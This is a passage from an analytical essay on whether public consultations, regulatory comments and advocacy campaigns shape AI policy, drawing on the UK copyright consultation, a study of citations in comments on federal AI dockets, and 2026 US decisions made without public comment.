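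Most respondents to the UK's copyright consultation rejected the government's preferred option, and 88% wanted the law to require a licence in all cases (Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026)). In March 2026, the government dropped its preference, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in the AI industry and in other countries.

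Respondents did not get everything they asked for, though.

| Issue | What most respondents wanted | Government's position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out | Reject it | No longer the preferred option |
| A licence for all training | Require it | Gather more evidence |
| Sources of training data | Developers should disclose them | Work with industry on best practice, with no legal duty for now |
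| Copyright in works made solely by AI | Remove it | Remove it |

The UK government agreed to abandon a plan and remove an old protection, but it didn't impose new duties on AI companies. Downing and colleagues suggested a similar pattern at the SEC, where opponents may find it easier to get a provision dropped than to get a new one adopted. The government also hadn't ruled out every form of copyright exception, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*.

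Officials knew that the respondents weren't typical of the public. In a December 2025 progress report, the government noted that the totals partly reflected the large response from creators, and that technology companies preferred options allowing more AI training (Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*). The government refused to adopt the position that 88% of respondents supported, which suggests that it did not treat the responses as votes.

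Pressure from Parliament is the main rival explanation. While the consultation was open, copyright became a major issue in the debate on a data bill. The Lords and Commons eventually agreed on a compromise requiring the government to publish its 2026 report and an economic assessment. The government also came to see naming a preferred option as a mistake. It might therefore have retreated with far fewer letters, especially since some AI companies and researchers also disliked the option because they thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries.

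The consultation still looks more influential than the parents' letter in New York. The government changed its position in the direction most respondents wanted and cited the responses as a reason. The record can't show whether the template letters added anything to the detailed submissions and the lobbying of Parliament.

### What people send to federal AI dockets

US agencies have finalised few binding rules on AI, so there are not many drafts and final versions to compare. Tran and colleagues instead studied what people submit. Their November 2026 paper looked for citations in comments on 40 dockets from ten federal agencies, including both proposed rules and requests for information. The method had five steps:

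1. They searched the Federal Register for AI terms and got 208 results. They kept dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.
2. They collected 13,698 comments, using freedom of information requests for 146 that were not public.
3. They removed 10,452 comments for being shorter than two pages. They also removed duplicates, extra attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments, or 19%.
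4. A language model extracted the citations. The researchers then used software and manual checks to sort the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.
5. A regression compared types of commenter at equal comment length. It also allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once.

The exclusions remove most of the public from the study. Individuals wrote 8,327 of the short comments, and 2,024 of the other 2,125 were form comments. Tran and colleagues left them out because short comments rarely contain much substance and because Balla and colleagues had found little sign that mass comments influence rules. That makes sense for a study of citations, but the results can't show whether campaigns on AI work. Tran and colleagues reproduce two near-identical comments, from an animation artist and a small-business owner,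 which object to AI companies using their work without consent. An agency might learn something from such a comment even if it cites nothing.

In the remaining comments, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. The middle column below shows the estimated figure for businesses multiplied by each group's ratio.

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Ratio to businesses (95% interval) |
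|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 (0.48–0.79) |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 (1.33–2.08) |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 (1.29–3.59) |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 2.32 (1.83–2.95) |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 (1.74–3.32) |

The groups differed most in how much research they cited. After adjusting for length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, government bodies five to six times as many, and civil society organisations more than three times as many.

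According to the paper's abstract, all three groups also cited significantly more legal sources than businesses, but the detailed results support this only for civil society, which cited 2.2 times as many. The estimates for universities and government bodies were also higher than for businesses, but the differences could be due to chance. Trade associations cited the most legal sources, at 3.3 times the business rate. Since these associations often represent companies, industry may be leaving the legal arguments to them. If so, counting only individual firms' comments would understate the evidence that industry supplies.

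Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out the differences in length among the comments an agency receives. In the regression, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, and universities cite about 2.4 times as much as businesses at the same length. A company that writes twice as much as a university would therefore be expected to cite about as many sources.

Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A company can describe its own test results without citing anything, and an advocacy group can cite ten articles that all repeat one claim. Websites were the most common kind of source, but Tran and colleagues didn't analyse their content, which could range from technical reports to opinion pieces. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, and other organisations cited their own work about as often. 38 commenters from several sectors accounted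 for 55% of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone don't appear to give industry control over the information that regulators see. The researchers studied what people submitted, but had no measure of whether officials read the sources or changed anything because of them. Companies can also use private meetings, lobbying and testimony to Congress, so they may not need to put their best evidence in a comment.

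The effect of public comments on AI policy is hard to measure. For example, the White House requested comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025 before publishing any draft, so nobody can compare the plan with an earlier version to see what the comments changed.

### What AI advocacy groups can show

Advocacy groups usually report how many people took part in a campaign, which is easier to establish than its effect. After the vote on the moratorium, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, announced that its campaigns had prompted more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies". It had also led a coalition of more than 140 groups and worked with Encode and the Tech Oversight Project to track votes and mobilise constituents.

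If accurate, 100,000 is a large number, about one person for every 3,400 US residents, which is close to the rate of calls in Michigan's smallest treatment group. But it covers more than one campaign, and the announcement doesn't break it down by state. Messages to Blackburn or Collins could have mattered a lot, while messages to Democrats who already opposed the moratorium could have added very little. By Dickens's estimate, 100,000 messages would have about a 5% chance of changing an average outcome in Congress. The chance would be higher on a vote as close as this one, at least before Collins joined.

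Outside accounts confirm that a broad coalition opposed the moratorium, but they don't show how much effect any one group's letters had. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nguyen that events had gone basically as Davis and Bannon described. His account is more credible because he could have credited AI safety groups instead. Still, he was describing how the campaign unfolded, and he may not have known why individual senators changed their minds.

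Encode's record shows why it helps to separate a group's letters from its other work. It sponsored SB 53, which gave it a role in promoting the bill that ordinary letter writers don't have. It also helped mobilise constituents against the moratorium. Both efforts ended in at least a partial victory, but the SB 53 result is evidence about working with legislators rather than about letters. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an outside source, confirms that the parents' letter in New York asked for no changes and that Hochul then signed a rewrite.

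The content of the appeals may also matter. *Urgent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to call their senators every day until Congress removed the moratorium. One commenter doubted that daily calls about parliamentary procedure would change minds and suggested raising substantive concerns instead, which might persuade even conservatives who cared about states' rights. Nobody tested this, but a campaign easily could by randomly assigning supporters to different scripts and recording how offices respond.

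Groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI also ask their supporters to contact politicians about AI risk. Counting the emails they generate or the politicians who sign a statement would measure activity and public support. To measure influence on votes, they would need a comparison group, as in Bergan's experiments. A campaign with too few volunteers to reach every undecided legislator could create a comparison group by choosing at random whom to contact first.

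### Decisions without a docket

The US government made some of its most important AI decisions in 2026 without giving the public a proposal to comment on. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that they amount to a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

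None of this required notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the president, and Congress has exempted export controls from the act's rulemaking procedures. A voluntary arrangement with companies isn't a binding rule. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

There is no proposed text to criticise, no docket for comments and no duty to answer them, so an outside expert who spots a flaw in the framework can't create the legal risk that a significant comment creates in an ordinary rulemaking. The government does have to deal directly with the companies to get access to their models. Everyone else can write to members of Congress, who could hold a hearing, demand the documents or pass a law requiring public comment.
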